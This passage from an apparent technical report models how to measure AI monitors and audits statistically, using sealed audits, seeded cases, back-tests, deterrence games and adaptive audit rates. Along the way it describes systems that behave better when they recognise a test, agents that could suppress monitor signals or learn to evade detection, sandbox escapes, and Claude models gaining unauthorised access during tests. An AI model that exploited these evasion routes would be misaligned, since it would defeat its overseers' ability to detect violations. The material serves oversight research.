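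Evaluation awareness most directly distorts estimates of how often violations occur. It can also distort the estimated detection rate if testers rely on the system to commit the violations. If the system behaves well whenever it notices a test, the test sample includes only the violations it commits when it doesn't notice, and these may be easier or harder to detect than the ones it would otherwise have committed.

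deVadoss calculates how much harm recognition can do to an audit. An auditor examines 400 cases and certifies that a system fails less than 5% of the time if at most 11 of them are failures. The true failure rate is 6%, so the system should not pass. But the system recognises some audit cases, and on those it fails 60% less often.

| Share of audit cases that the system recognises | Chance of wrongful certification |
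|---|---|
| None | 0.2% |
| A quarter | 1.5% |
| Half | 9% |
| Three quarters | 33% |
| All | 74% |

Suppose a hypothetical system fails 60% less often when it recognises that a case is a test. If it recognises every case in a 400-case audit, its failure rate falls from 6% to 2.4%, and the auditor expects about 10 failures instead of 24. A larger audit makes the problem worse. With 1,600 cases and the same standard of proof, the system would pass more than 99.9% of the time, because the auditor would be measuring the wrong rate more precisely.

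deVadoss's remedy is a sealed audit. Before the month begins, the auditor randomly chooses which of the deployment's cases to examine, for example the 7th, the 1,912th and so on. The auditor then publishes a cryptographic commitment to the list, which works like a sealed envelope: nobody can read the list yet, and the auditor can't alter it later. After the system has finished the work, independent judges assess the chosen cases, and the auditor reveals the list so that others can check it. Since the system has no information about which cases are on the list, it fails on them as often as on the rest. The chance of wrongful certification stays at 0.2% however good the system is at recognising tests.

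This works only if the judges are independent and the system can't observe the audit while doing its task. Like any random audit, it is better suited to failures that affect a few percent of cases than to rarer ones. In the running example, a random sample of 400 transcripts has only a 4% chance of containing at least one violation.

### When behaviour responds to the monitor

OpenAI found that its agents wrote markedly less reasoning once they knew they were being monitored, 凤凰网科技 reports. If a monitor relies on that reasoning, testing it on agents that don't know they are being monitored will probably overstate its detection rate in deployment.

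The detection figures in the CURA study all come from agents that were not trying to avoid the alarm. Kumar and colleagues warn that an agent trying to avoid it could easily suppress several of the signals, and they claim only that CURA helps to oversee agents that fail by accident. They also recommend never training an agent against its own monitor, because that could teach it to evade the monitor.

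The detection rate can fall in deployment even if nobody adapts to the monitor. Suppose 50 new accounts start breaking the rules each month, and each commits one violation a month until the operator closes it. The monitor always catches 40 of the 50 and never catches the other 10. In the first month it detects 40 of 50 violations, or 80%. The operator closes those 40 accounts but the other 10 stay open, so in the second month the monitor detects 40 of 60. By the sixth month it detects 40 of 100, or 40%. A test set modelled on new accounts would still give 80%, because it leaves out violations by accounts that the monitor missed in earlier months.

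### Seeded cases in live traffic

An operator can make a test more realistic by placing seeded cases among live transcripts. Airports have done something similar for decades with threat image projection, software that adds pictures of weapons or explosives to X-ray images of passengers' bags during normal screening. After the screener decides, the software reveals that the item was artificial and records the result. Supervisors learn how often each screener detects such items in ordinary working conditions. However, screeners can come to recognise pictures they have seen before, and the method can't test hand searches because there is no object in the bag to find. To test the whole checkpoint, airports send through testers who carry fake weapons.

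Staff could add 50 finished transcripts containing violations to the million that an AI deployment produces in a month. The current monitor scores them, and the flagged ones go into the reviewers' usual queue. This measures the pipeline at its current settings and workload. The monitored system never sees the seeded transcripts, so it can't recognise them as tests. Staff have to keep the list of seeded cases from reviewers, remove those cases from the violation counts, and make sure that nobody closes an account because of one.

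Too many seeded cases would make the test less realistic. If the monitor flags 45 of the 50 seeded cases, the share of flags that contain a violation rises from 1.6% to 2.4%. Reviewers tend to miss more violations when violations are rare, so a larger increase could make them more alert than usual.

Seeding does not make the violations more realistic. The operator can partly check their realism by showing reviewers pairs of transcripts, one seeded and one a confirmed real violation, and asking which is which. If reviewers cannot tell them apart, they will be right about half the time. If they identify the seeded transcript in 40 of 50 pairs, the exact 95% interval for their accuracy is 66% to 90%, so the seeded transcripts differ from the real ones in some way that a monitor could also use. Passing this check is weaker evidence than failing it, because the confirmed violations are all ones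 that somebody caught, and undetected ones may look different.

### Back-testing on real incidents

Back-testing means running a monitor on transcripts of real violations. AISI back-tested a monitor for cheating in evaluations by estimating its miss rate on examples of cheating that people had identified by hand. AISI treated the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

Real incidents avoid the doubts about artificial cases, but they are few. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases where Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. Anthropic first scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. This scan had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts in two stages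 and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding four out of four known incidents supports a detection rate of at least 47%, with 95% confidence. This bound assumes that the four are a random sample of all such incidents, which is doubtful. An earlier automated search had found three of them, so they may be the kind that automated searches find easily. That search missed the fourth because it never covered the relevant transcripts, and a back-test of its ability to recognise incidents would not have revealed this gap in coverage.

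Griffin and colleagues add that incidents from an old model show how that model misbehaved, and its successor may misbehave differently. An operator also needs to know whether the monitor would catch the most dangerous violations, and needs to know this before the first one happens, when there are no such incidents to test on.

### Reporting the worst category

An operator who divides the test cases into kinds can report the lowest detection rate among those kinds as well as the average. If the monitor catches at least 60% of every tested kind, it catches at least 60% of any mixture of them, so the operator doesn't need to guess the mix in deployment.

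The lowest observed rate is a poor estimate of the detection rate in the worst category, because rates in small categories vary by chance. If a monitor's true detection rate is 90% in each of ten categories, and each has five test cases, there is a 57% chance that at least one category will show a rate of 60% or less. The operator should use lower confidence bounds instead, with no correction for the number of categories. The lowest of the ten 95% bounds is a valid 95% bound for the worst category, since it can be too high only if that category's own bound is too high. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is at least 80% in every category, the operator needs 14 cases in each with no misses, or 140 in all, compared with 14 in all for the same claim about the average.

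A random audit needs far more cases than a seeded one to support a claim about a rare group. In an example from deVadoss, 1% of cases belong to a group with a failure rate of 15%, while the rest fail 2% of the time. An audit of 400 random cases has an 85% chance of certifying that the overall rate is below 5%, but only about four of those cases come from the group. Certifying a group of that size with an acceptable failure rate would take about 312 cases from the group, and a random audit would need about 31,200 cases to include that many. With seeded cases, staff can make more of the kind they need.

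### Allowing for untested kinds

Even the worst category is only the worst of those that somebody tested. A sensitivity bound shows how much the untested kinds could matter. If a share ε of real violations is of an untested kind, then

deployment detection rate = (1 − ε) × rate for tested kinds + ε × rate for untested kinds.

The last term can't be negative, so the detection rate is at least (1 − ε) times the bound for the tested kinds. The table applies this to the monitor that flagged 45 of 50 test violations, assuming the test cases fairly represent the tested kinds.

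| Share of real violations of an untested kind (ε) | Lower bound on the detection rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.78 |
| 10% | 0.70 |
| 30% | 0.55 |
| 50% | 0.39 |

At ε = 0.3, flagging 450 of 500 test violations would raise the bound only from 0.55 to 0.61. Extending the test set to cover more kinds of violation, so that ε falls to 0.1, would raise it to 0.70 if the bound for the tested kinds stayed the same. Once a test has a few dozen cases, adding new kinds can therefore raise the bound more than adding cases of the old kinds.

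The test can't measure ε, but violations found in other ways can be used to estimate it roughly. Suppose staff and customers report 20 violations, and 3 are of a kind missing from the test set. The exact upper bound on ε is then 38%, with 97.5% confidence. The detection rate for the tested kinds is at least 0.782, also with 97.5% confidence, so the overall detection rate is at least 0.49 with 95% confidence. Like the earlier bounds from reported violations, this one is too optimistic if people rarely notice the kinds missing from the test.

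### Deliberately hard tests

Some evaluators try to make test violations harder to detect than real ones, so that they don't have to argue that the two are alike. If they succeed, the measured detection rate is a lower bound on the rate in deployment. The operator still has to argue that the test is harder than deployment. This can be plausible, because testers can study the monitor and make many attempts, while a deployed system may know little about the monitor and have only one chance.

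The weakness is the assumption that difficulty is a single scale, when a violation can be elaborate and still easy to detect. CURA's alarm caught most failures in tasks that used several applications, but few of the quick, quiet failures. In AISI's sandbox experiment, the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex operations, according to 凤凰网科技. A test made up of elaborate violations would have overestimated how well both monitors detect simpler ones.

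Testers also can't be sure they have found the hardest cases. Griffin and colleagues point out that even if no feasible alternative would have given a different miss rate, the true rate could still lie outside the measured range. As testers try harder to fool a monitor, some of their cases may also become so ambiguous that reviewers disagree about whether they are violations.

Even when hard test cases give a conservative detection rate, they can lead an operator to overestimate how many violations occurred. Suppose a monitor detects 80% of real violations but only 50% of the hard test cases. An operator who used the test rate would infer from 80 confirmed detections that 160 violations had occurred, when the true number was 100. The operator might then reject a useful monitor or pay for unnecessary audits. A lower bound from hard cases is useful for a safety claim about the kinds of violation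 those cases cover, but estimating how many violations occur requires cases that are as typical as possible.

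## Choosing an audit rate from uncertain estimates

An operator may audit transcripts to estimate how many violations the monitor misses, to catch some of those violations, or to deter people from committing them. These purposes require different audit rates. For estimation, the rate depends on the precision the operator wants. In the running example, certifying that the monitor detects at least half of all violations took 37,300 reviews that found no violations, or 3.7% of the unflagged transcripts. For catching violations, the rate depends on how many there are, where they are likely to be and how well reviewers recognise them. For deterrence, it depends on what a violator could gain and lose.

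### Catching at least one violation

Suppose reviewers read each unflagged transcript with probability p and recognise a violation, when they read one, with probability r. They catch a given violation with probability pr and miss it with probability 1 − pr. If there are k violations and the outcomes are independent, reviewers miss all of them with probability (1 − pr)ᵏ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

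1 − (1 − pr)ᵏ.

In the running example, k is 20. The table uses three values of r: 1, for a perfect reviewer; 30/55, the share of sabotaged assignments that people flagged in the auditors' study; and the lower confidence bound on that share.

| Reviewers' detection rate | Chance of a catch at a 2% audit rate | Audit rate for a 95% chance | Transcripts to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33% | 14% | 138,000 |
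| 54.5% (point estimate) | 20% | 25.5% | 254,000 |
| 40.6% (lower bound) | 15% | 34% | 341,000 |

These figures are too optimistic if reviewers tend to miss the same violations. In the extreme case, all 20 violations use one trick, which reviewers either always or never recognise. If there is a 54.5% chance that they recognise it, the chance of catching at least one violation can't exceed 54.5%, even if they read every transcript.

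Random audits offer little protection against a single irreversible act, such as deleting a company's only backups. With k = 1, the chance of catching the act is pr, or 1.1% at a 2% audit rate. At that rate, the first catch comes at about the 92nd violation on average, which may be acceptable for minor misconduct that happens 20 times a month. If reviewers read the transcript after the task has ended, even certain detection would come too late to stop an irreversible act, so the operator needs controls that can prevent it, such as human approval or restricted access to tools.

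Repeated audits work better against a fault that stays in place. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a firm's 20 controls each year and detects 80% of the deficiencies in them. The chance of catching a given deficient control is 32% in one audit and 69% over three.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) uses the same calculation to plan audits of people's understanding. AI now writes most of the code at leading AI companies. The paper proposes that independent auditors select pieces of research and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI help. If they can't, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the work until it has fixed the problem. The table shows how many audits it takes to find at least one failure.

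| Share of work that would fail | 50% chance | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

If 25% of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits each quarter give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, which would then lead to closer scrutiny. The table assumes that auditors choose work at random, that failures are independent, and that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognised only 54.5% of failures, 17 audits would give a 92% chance, and a 99% chance would take 32 audits.

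When failures are rarer, Bodkin and colleagues recommend using signs of risk to choose what to audit. In the running example, suppose as before that 16 of the 20 misses are among the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged transcripts. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one violation, reviewers who recognise 54.5% of violations would need to read 3,130 of those transcripts, compared with 254,000 chosen from all unflagged transcripts.

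### When an audit deters

Suppose a violation brings a gain of g, and the violator loses L if reviewers catch it. The expected payoff is g − prL, so violating doesn't pay if

p × r × L > g.

If a violation earns $1,000 and getting caught costs $50,000, the probability of detection has to exceed 2%. Reviewers who recognise 54.5% of violations must then read more than 3.7% of transcripts.

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) derives an equivalent condition for people who can fake information about themselves, such as loan applicants. In its example, an applicant can qualify by earning a credential, which costs 0.6, or by overstating their assets, which costs 0.2. The penalty for getting caught is 2. Faking saves 0.4, so it is worthwhile only if the probability of detection is below 20%.

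*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* compares a firm's cost of complying to its expected loss from not complying, which is the probability of detection times the total loss if caught. It concludes that the probability of detection matters more than the fine. This holds if a firm that gets caught also loses something besides the fine, such as customers. Raising the probability of detection by a tenth then raises the expected loss by a tenth, while raising the fine by a tenth raises it by less because the fine is only part of the loss.

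A violator's chance of getting caught can be far from the average. In the running example, the monitor flags 80% of violations. If reviewers read every flagged transcript and recognise 54.5% of the violations they read, someone who knows nothing about the monitor faces a 43.6% chance of detection, and auditing 2% of the unflagged transcripts adds only 0.2 percentage points. But someone with a trick that the monitor can't detect faces only the random audit, which has a 1.1% chance of catching them. To deter that person, the loss from being caught has to be about 92 times the gain from the violation. Random audits therefore deter mainly people who know how to evade the monitor.

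False findings weaken deterrence, because people who comply also risk the penalty. If reviewers wrongly report a harmless transcript with probability f, a violation raises the expected loss by only p(r − f)L. In the auditors' study, r − f was about 20 percentage points, so deterrence would be 2.7 times weaker than if there were no false findings. An appeals process that overturned false findings would restore the lost deterrence.

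The gain from a violation also varies with the kind of work. Suppose half the transcripts concern finance, where a violation earns $4,000, and half concern customer support, where it earns $1,000. If getting caught costs $50,000 and reviewers are perfect, deterring violations requires auditing just over 8% of finance transcripts and just over 2% of customer support transcripts. A uniform rate of 5% requires almost as many audits but doesn't deter violations in finance.

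Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, propose using Stackelberg security games to choose audit rates. In these models, a defender commits to a randomised plan for protecting several targets, and an attacker observes the plan before choosing which target to attack. The US Coast Guard and Los Angeles International Airport have used these models to schedule patrols. Kim and colleagues stress that audits should be random, because attackers can exploit a predictable pattern even if they learn only part of it.

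An operator can announce the audit rate without revealing which transcripts reviewers will read. The announcement matters because people respond to the rate they expect. If they believe the operator audits 1% of transcripts, auditing 5% deters them no more than auditing 1% would, at least until they learn otherwise.

### The inspection game

An inspector who never finds violations has little reason to keep auditing. Game theorists study this problem with the inspection game, in which one player decides whether to violate a rule and the other decides whether to inspect. In the version used in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009), an inspection costs the inspector C and always detects any violation, which earns the inspector a reward R. A violator gains G but incurs a penalty L if inspected. Each cell below lists the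 possible violator's payoff first and the inspector's second.

| | Inspect | Don't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Violate | G − L, R − C | G, 0 |
| Comply | 0, −C | 0, 0 |

If L is larger than G and R is larger than C, no pair of fixed choices is stable. If the inspector always inspects, the other player complies, which makes inspection a waste of money. Once the inspector stops, the other player benefits from violating again, and inspection becomes worthwhile again.

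In the only equilibrium, which is mixed, each player randomises at a rate that leaves the other indifferent. The inspector is indifferent when the violation rate times R equals C, so the violation rate is C/R. The other player is indifferent when the inspection rate times L equals G, so the inspection rate is G/L.

At equilibrium, the penalty L affects only the inspection rate. If L doubles, violating becomes unattractive at first and violations fall. Inspecting is then no longer worthwhile, so the inspector cuts back until the inspection rate has halved and violating is as attractive as before. Tsebelis (1990) concluded that, under a wide variety of conditions, heavier penalties have no effect on crime at equilibrium. Weissing and Ostrom (1991) replied that the argument holds in some cases but not in others.

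Better detection reduces violations in this model. If inspectors recognise a violation with probability r, the equilibrium violation rate is C/(rR) and the equilibrium inspection rate is G/(rL). At r = 54.5%, both rates are 1.8 times as high as they would be if inspectors recognised every violation.

Rauhut and Junker tested the theory on 196 people, who played 30 rounds for real money. Players could steal from each other, and inspectors could pay to check them. The theory predicted that raising the penalty from 6 points to 25 would leave the theft rate at 50% and cut the inspection rate from 83% to 20%. Both rates fell, but inspections fell less than predicted, and the penalty affected theft more than inspections. Heavier penalties may therefore deter people even when the equilibrium argument implies they won't.

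The equilibrium argument also fails if the inspector can bind itself to an audit rate. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call this inspector leadership. An operator who commits to a rate just above G/L makes compliance the better choice and keeps auditing even when there is nothing to find. A larger penalty then lets the operator audit less. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, prove this for people who can misreport their circumstances to get benefits. If the penalty doubles, the auditor can halve the audit rate without changing anyone's behaviour.

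Even with commitment, a small error in the audit rate can have a large effect. In one of Das and colleagues' examples, everyone lies if the audit rate is below 25% and everyone tells the truth if it is above. The auditor's payoff is at most 0.25 below the threshold and almost 1.9 just above it. An operator who slightly overestimates reviewers' detection rate could set the audit rate below the threshold.

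### How much deterrence is worth buying

People differ in how much they lose when caught. Suppose their losses are spread evenly between 10 and 100 times what they gain from a violation. A 5% chance of detection deters everyone who would lose more than 20 times the gain, or 89% of people. Deterring the other 11% takes a 10% chance, which doubles the cost of auditing. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that the best uniform audit rate is typically too low to deter everyone. They describe full deterrence as optimal only as audits become costless, but their theorem allows exceptions. In this example, full deterrence is best if auditing everything would cost less than about 1.1 times the value of deterring everyone.

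The operator has to estimate how losses are distributed, and Ebrahimi and Franceschetti bound the effect of errors in this estimate. If the estimated share of people below each level of loss is never off by more than a fraction e, the operator loses at most 2e times the value of deterring everyone, compared with using the best possible rate. With an error of five percentage points, the operator therefore loses at most 10% of that value. The bound doesn't cover errors in the gain or the probability of detection, which it assumes the operator knows.

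Das and colleagues consider an auditor who knows the payoffs but not the mix of people, which may change every round. The total shortfall of their learning method against the best fixed policy grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so quadrupling the rounds halves the bound on the average shortfall per round.

Auditing more than is needed to deter cheating can do harm. In a simple version of Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, where everyone who might cheat has the same gain and loss, accuracy is highest at the lowest audit rate that stops cheating. Further audits find no more cheats but wrongly flag more honest people. Replacing audits with heavier penalties can also do harm. If the harm to a wrongly accused person rises with the square of the penalty, halving the audit rate and doubling the penalty keeps deterrence the same but doubles the total harm.

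### Who responds to deterrence

A deterrence model is reasonable for a firm that compares the cost of complying with the expected penalty. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) applies one to companies that must remove data from trained models. The company weighs the loss of model performance against a possible fine, while an auditor decides how intensively to inspect. The model also suits people who use or help train AI systems, such as account holders who could lose access or contractors who could lose work.

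It is less clearly suited to the AI systems themselves. Kim and colleagues apply their framework to the people and institutions around a model, and explicitly avoid attributing agency to the model. A deployed model pays no fine when a reviewer confirms a violation. The finding can change the model's behaviour only if developers use it in training or the model takes into account that it might be discovered.

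In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply deterrence to models through training. They define a model as having an incentive to do something if the training signal makes that behaviour more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. The deterrence condition is then met when violations earn less reward on average than compliance. But as Kumar and colleagues warned, training can also teach a model to avoid detection, which lowers r.

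In Agarwal and colleagues' game, one model solves problems and another decides whether to audit the answers. As in the inspection game, a larger penalty for the solver lowers the equilibrium audit rate but doesn't change the rate of bad answers, which depends on the auditor's rewards. If the auditor gains 1 for each catch and loses 0.1 for each audit, the solver gives bad answers 10% of the time at equilibrium. If the auditor loses a further 0.5 for auditing a good answer, the figure rises to 40%, because auditing is then worthwhile only when bad answers are more common. Bad answers could also become more common if managers punish human reviewers for false alarms.

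Learning models may never settle at this equilibrium, so Agarwal and colleagues adjusted the rewards during training, using a controller that chose among eight sets of rewards. They trained two copies of a small coding model. One copy, the solver, wrote programs or abstained, and the other wrote tests to expose bugs. The share of tasks on which the solver gave a wrong program fell from 62% to 29%, while it stayed around 60% in three comparison runs with fixed rewards. On a separate benchmark, the solver again gave fewer wrong programs, but it abstained much more and solved fewer tasks than one of the comparison models. Each method had only one main training run. Running the programs also gave a clear verdict on each answer, which human review of transcripts often can't.

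### Three ways to use an uncertain detection rate

The operator can set the audit rate using the point estimate of reviewers' detection rate, 54.5%, or its lower bound, 40.6%. Using the lower bound makes the audit large enough even if reviewers are worse than the test suggested. The operator can also assign a loss to each outcome and choose the audit rate that minimises the expected loss, averaged over the posterior distribution of the detection rate.

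The estimated time for an audit has to include checking false alarms. Suppose a reviewer takes 5 minutes to read a transcript, and a second person spends 30 minutes checking each one the reviewer reports. In the auditors' study, people who flagged 54.5% of the sabotaged assignments also flagged 35% of the honest ones. At those rates, each transcript takes 15.4 minutes on average, about two thirds of which is spent checking false alarms. A stricter standard for reporting a transcript would reduce the false alarms but also the detection rate. The assumed reading time of 5 minutes is optimistic, since the auditors in the study had 90 minutes.

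At 15.4 minutes per transcript, a random audit with a 95% chance of catching at least one of the 20 misses takes about 65,000 hours a month using the point estimate and 88,000 using the lower bound. Both calculations take the 95% target as given, whereas minimising expected loss tests whether the target is worth the review time. Even the first reviews take about 23,500 hours per violation found. If the operator's loss from failing to catch any violation is equivalent to less than that many hours of review, the best random audit for this purpose is none. Among the 10,000 highest-scoring transcripts, the first reviews take only about 300 hours per violation found.

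The table compares the three rules for catching at least one of the 16 misses in that group and for deterring people who can evade the monitor. For deterrence, the loss when caught is 50 times the gain, and second checks remove false findings before anyone is penalized. Catching none of the misses counts as a loss of 5,000 reviewer hours, and losing deterrence as a loss of 25,500. The prior for the detection rate is uniform.

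| Rule | Reviews to catch | Hours | Reviews to deter | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 3,130 | 800 | 36,500 | 9,400 |
| Lower bound | 4,210 | 1,080 | 49,000 | 12,600 |
| Expected loss | 3,180 | 820 | 47,100 | 12,100 |

When the aim is to catch at least one case, minimising expected loss gives nearly the same audit as using the point estimate, because small errors in the estimated detection rate have little effect. If the true rate is 40.6%, the audit based on the point estimate still has an 89% chance of catching something. Basing the audit on the lower bound would raise that chance to 95% but take about 280 more hours.

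The point estimate is a poor basis for an audit rate meant to deter violations. If reviewers detect even slightly less than 54.5% of violations, violating is worthwhile, and the posterior probability of that is about one half. Using the lower bound reduces this probability to about 2%. Minimising expected loss gives an audit almost as large as the lower bound does, and a larger one if losing deterrence would be worse. If losing deterrence were as bad as having to review every unflagged transcript, the best audit would be about 54,500 reviews.

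The audit rate that minimises expected loss depends on how much harm a missed violation would do, which the operator may not know. Using a confidence bound doesn't require that estimate, so an outsider can check the result more easily. But choosing a 95% or 97.5% confidence level is also a judgement about how much error to accept, and the level stays the same whether a mistake would be trivial or disastrous.

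### When worst cases pile up

Using a cautious value for every uncertain quantity can use up all the hours available for audits. Under the point estimates, the audit of high-scoring transcripts takes 800 hours. Suppose the operator instead uses the lower bound for reviewers' detection rate, the upper end of the interval for their false-alarm rate (50%), and 8 misses in the group instead of 16. Separately, these changes add 34%, 30% and 83% to the hours required. Together they more than triple the total to about 2,560 hours, which would leave an operator with 1,000 hours no time for other audits.

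Much of this increase is excess caution, as with the joint bound for a multi-stage pipeline. The operator can instead apply the margin once, to the total hours. With uniform priors for the detection and false-alarm rates, there is a 97.5% probability that the audit needs less than about 1,150 hours, compared with the 1,400 hours that result from setting each rate at its own bound. The number of misses also needs an estimate. A low estimate is cautious when the aim is to catch at least one miss, since fewer misses are harder to catch, but a high estimate is cautious when assessing the harm they do.

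If even the joint figure requires more reviews than the operator can do, the operator should claim less, for example an 80% chance of a catch instead of 95%. Going back to the point estimates would only make the plan look feasible. Better measurement can also reduce the number of reviews needed. If reviewers had recognised 300 of 550 independent test cases instead of 30 of 55, the lower bound would be about 50%, and the cautious audit would shrink from 4,210 reviews to about 3,400, saving about 210 hours every month. Reading the 495 extra cases at five minutes each would take about 41 hours once, plus the time to create them.

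## Changing the audit rate as evidence accumulates

An audit rate based on 55 test cases has to be high, because 55 cases leave a lot of doubt about how well reviewers recognise violations. The operator can revise the rate as more results come in. Factory inspectors worked out rules for this in the 1940s, and those rules show how much a good record can reduce inspection and what can go wrong.

### Continuous sampling in factories

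In 1943 Harold Dodge published CSP-1, a plan for inspecting units as they come off a production line. The inspector chooses two numbers in advance: a sampling fraction f and what *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) calls the clearing number, i. SQC Online's *Switching Between Screening and Sampling According to CSP-1* gives the two switching rules:

- Inspect every unit until i units in a row are free of defects, then inspect only a fraction f.
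- As soon as an inspected unit is defective, go back to inspecting every unit.

If a share p of units is defective, the long-run share that the inspector examines is f ÷ [f + (1 − f)(1 − p)ⁱ]. The table uses a clearing number (i) of 100 and a sampling fraction (f) of 10%, and assumes the inspector replaces every defective unit found.

| Defective when made | Inspected | Defective when shipped |
|---|---|---|
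| 0.5% | 15% | 0.4% |
| 2% | 46% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 95% | 0.25% |

The share of shipped units that are defective peaks at 1.1%, when about 2% of units are defective before inspection. Fewer defects ship when the process is better, because it makes fewer, and also when it is worse, because inspectors then check nearly every unit. The standards body ASTM (2021) calls the maximum shipped defect rate the average outgoing quality limit.

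Dodge's limit assumes that the process is in statistical control. *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, by Derman, Johns and Lieberman, defines this as every unit having the same probability of being defective, independently of the others. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that without this assumption the plan still guarantees a limit, though a different one. The worst process makes only good units during full inspection and only defective ones during sampling. If inspectors sample at random, an average of nine defective units get through before they find the tenth, and 100 good units follow. Nine of every 110 units, or 8.2%, are then defective when they leave the factory.

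ISO 2859-1, an international standard for inspecting goods in lots, has three levels of inspection. Inspectors start at the normal level and switch as follows:

- From normal to tightened, if they reject two lots within any five or fewer in a row.
- From tightened to normal, after they accept five lots in a row. If they reject five lots in total before that happens, they stop accepting the product until the supplier improves it.
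- From normal to reduced, if production is steady and 10 lots in a row would have passed a stricter limit. Under plans that allow at most one defective item per sample, the requirement is 15 accepted lots in a row.
- From reduced to normal, as soon as they reject a lot or production becomes irregular.

The standard's plans are based on an acceptance quality limit, which ASTM defines as the worst tolerable average quality over a continuing series of lots. The buyer is protected because a bad supplier soon faces tightened inspection, not because the limit caps the defects that reach the buyer. If inspectors reject 20% of a supplier's lots, any five lots have a 26% chance of including at least two rejections, compared with 0.4% if they reject 2%.

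Neither scheme transfers directly to monitoring, because violations are so rare. Suppose an operator samples 2% of transcripts and wants a CSP-1 guarantee that at most 20 violations per million get through. The clearing number would have to be about 107,000, and the guarantee would hold only if reviewers recognised every violation they read.

### An audit rate that follows the evidence

Operators can learn much faster how well reviewers recognise violations, because staff can make as many seeded test cases as they need. Suppose the target is again a 95% chance of catching at least one of the 20 violations the monitor missed. The required audit rate is (1 − 0.05^(1/20)) ÷ r, or 0.139 ÷ r, where r is the reviewers' detection rate. The operator can then follow a simple monthly routine:

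1. Send reviewers a batch of seeded cases mixed in with ordinary transcripts.
2. Update a confidence sequence for r, which stays valid however often the operator looks.
3. Divide 0.139 by the lower end of the sequence to get the next month's audit rate.

The table shows how the rate changes if reviewers keep recognising 54.5% of the cases. The middle columns use the exact bound for a single calculation. The last two use the mixture confidence sequence, which operators need if they revise the rate every month.

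| Cases recognised | Lower bound, one look | Audit rate | Lower bound, any number of looks | Audit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 55 | 40.6% | 34.3% | 34.1% | 40.8% |
| 300 of 550 | 50.3% | 27.7% | 47.2% | 29.5% |
| 3,000 of 5,500 | 53.2% | 26.1% | 52.0% | 26.7% |

Both audit rates approach 25.5%, the rate the operator would choose if they knew that r was 54.5%. Allowing unlimited revision adds 6.5 percentage points to the audit rate at first, but 0.6 points by the last row.

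Few operators could read a quarter of their traffic, but the same routine works for the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged transcripts, which contain 16 of the 20 misses. The number of reviews needed in this group falls from about 5,000 a month to 3,620 and then 3,280.

The operator can also use these figures to decide when more testing is worthwhile. The value of information from a test is the expected improvement in later decisions. Suppose each seeded case takes an hour to create and five minutes to read, while an ordinary review takes 15.4 minutes on average, including second checks. Going from 55 seeded cases to 550 takes about 540 hours and saves about 360 hours a month, so the operator recovers that time within two months. Going from 550 to 5,500 takes about 5,400 hours and saves 86 a month, so recovering the time takes more than five years. By then the operator will probably have replaced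 the monitor, the model and some of the reviewers.

### When fewer audits hide a mistake

The routine above takes the number of misses as given. An operator who also revises that number from audit results faces a feedback problem, because auditing less produces less evidence about whether the lower rate was a mistake.

Suppose the operator audits 10% of unflagged transcripts and cuts the rate to 0.1% after a month with no findings. If the monitor misses 20 violations a month and reviewers recognise 54.5% of the violations they read, a 10% audit finds nothing in about one month out of three. After the cut, the chance of finding a violation is 1.1% a month, so the operator would take almost eight years on average to discover the mistake, and would never discover it if audits stopped completely. If the rate never fell below 2%, the chance would be 20% a month and the average wait about five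 months.

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) simulates this problem in product development. A company scores each proposed change to an AI product with an offline evaluation. It releases changes with high scores, drops those with low scores, and runs an A/B test (a randomised experiment on users) for those in between. Once the rule is in place, the company no longer measures how the high-scoring changes affect users. Schultzberg proves that any failure rate among these changes is compatible with the data from the remaining experiments.

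From the seventh period of the simulation, large gains in the evaluation score no longer benefit users. The company keeps releasing about 19 of 150 proposed changes per period, and 31% of those released are harmful or useless, compared with the promised limit of 10%. An alarm based on the ordinary A/B tests detects this break in only 1.7% of runs. When the company also runs experiments on a random 40% of the changes it releases, an alarm based on those experiments detects the break in 96% of runs, after a median of 3.5 periods. Bad releases after the break fall from 59 per run to 23.

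The 40% rate doesn't carry over to transcript review. For experiments, it amounts to seven or eight per period, and each one measures the effect that matters. In the running example, it would mean reviewing about 398,000 unflagged transcripts, nearly all of them harmless. Schultzberg treats the best rate as an open value-of-information question.

#### Choosing the minimum rate

A minimum audit rate also limits how much a single violation can count for in a weighted estimate, which limits the estimate's variance. If reviewers had a probability π of reading a violation, that violation contributes (1 − π)/π to the variance of the estimated total. Suppose reviewers read 30% of the high-scoring group and recognise every violation they read. The table shows the effect of the minimum rate for the other 984,920 unflagged transcripts, which contain four misses.

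| Minimum rate | Reviews a month | Most that one violation can count for | Standard deviation of estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 985 | 1,000 | 64 |
| 1% | 9,850 | 100 | 21 |
| 5% | 49,200 | 20 | 11 |

Even with 9,850 extra reviews, the standard deviation of the estimate is about as large as the true number of misses. A low minimum audit rate is therefore more useful for eventually detecting a large problem than for estimating the size of a small one.

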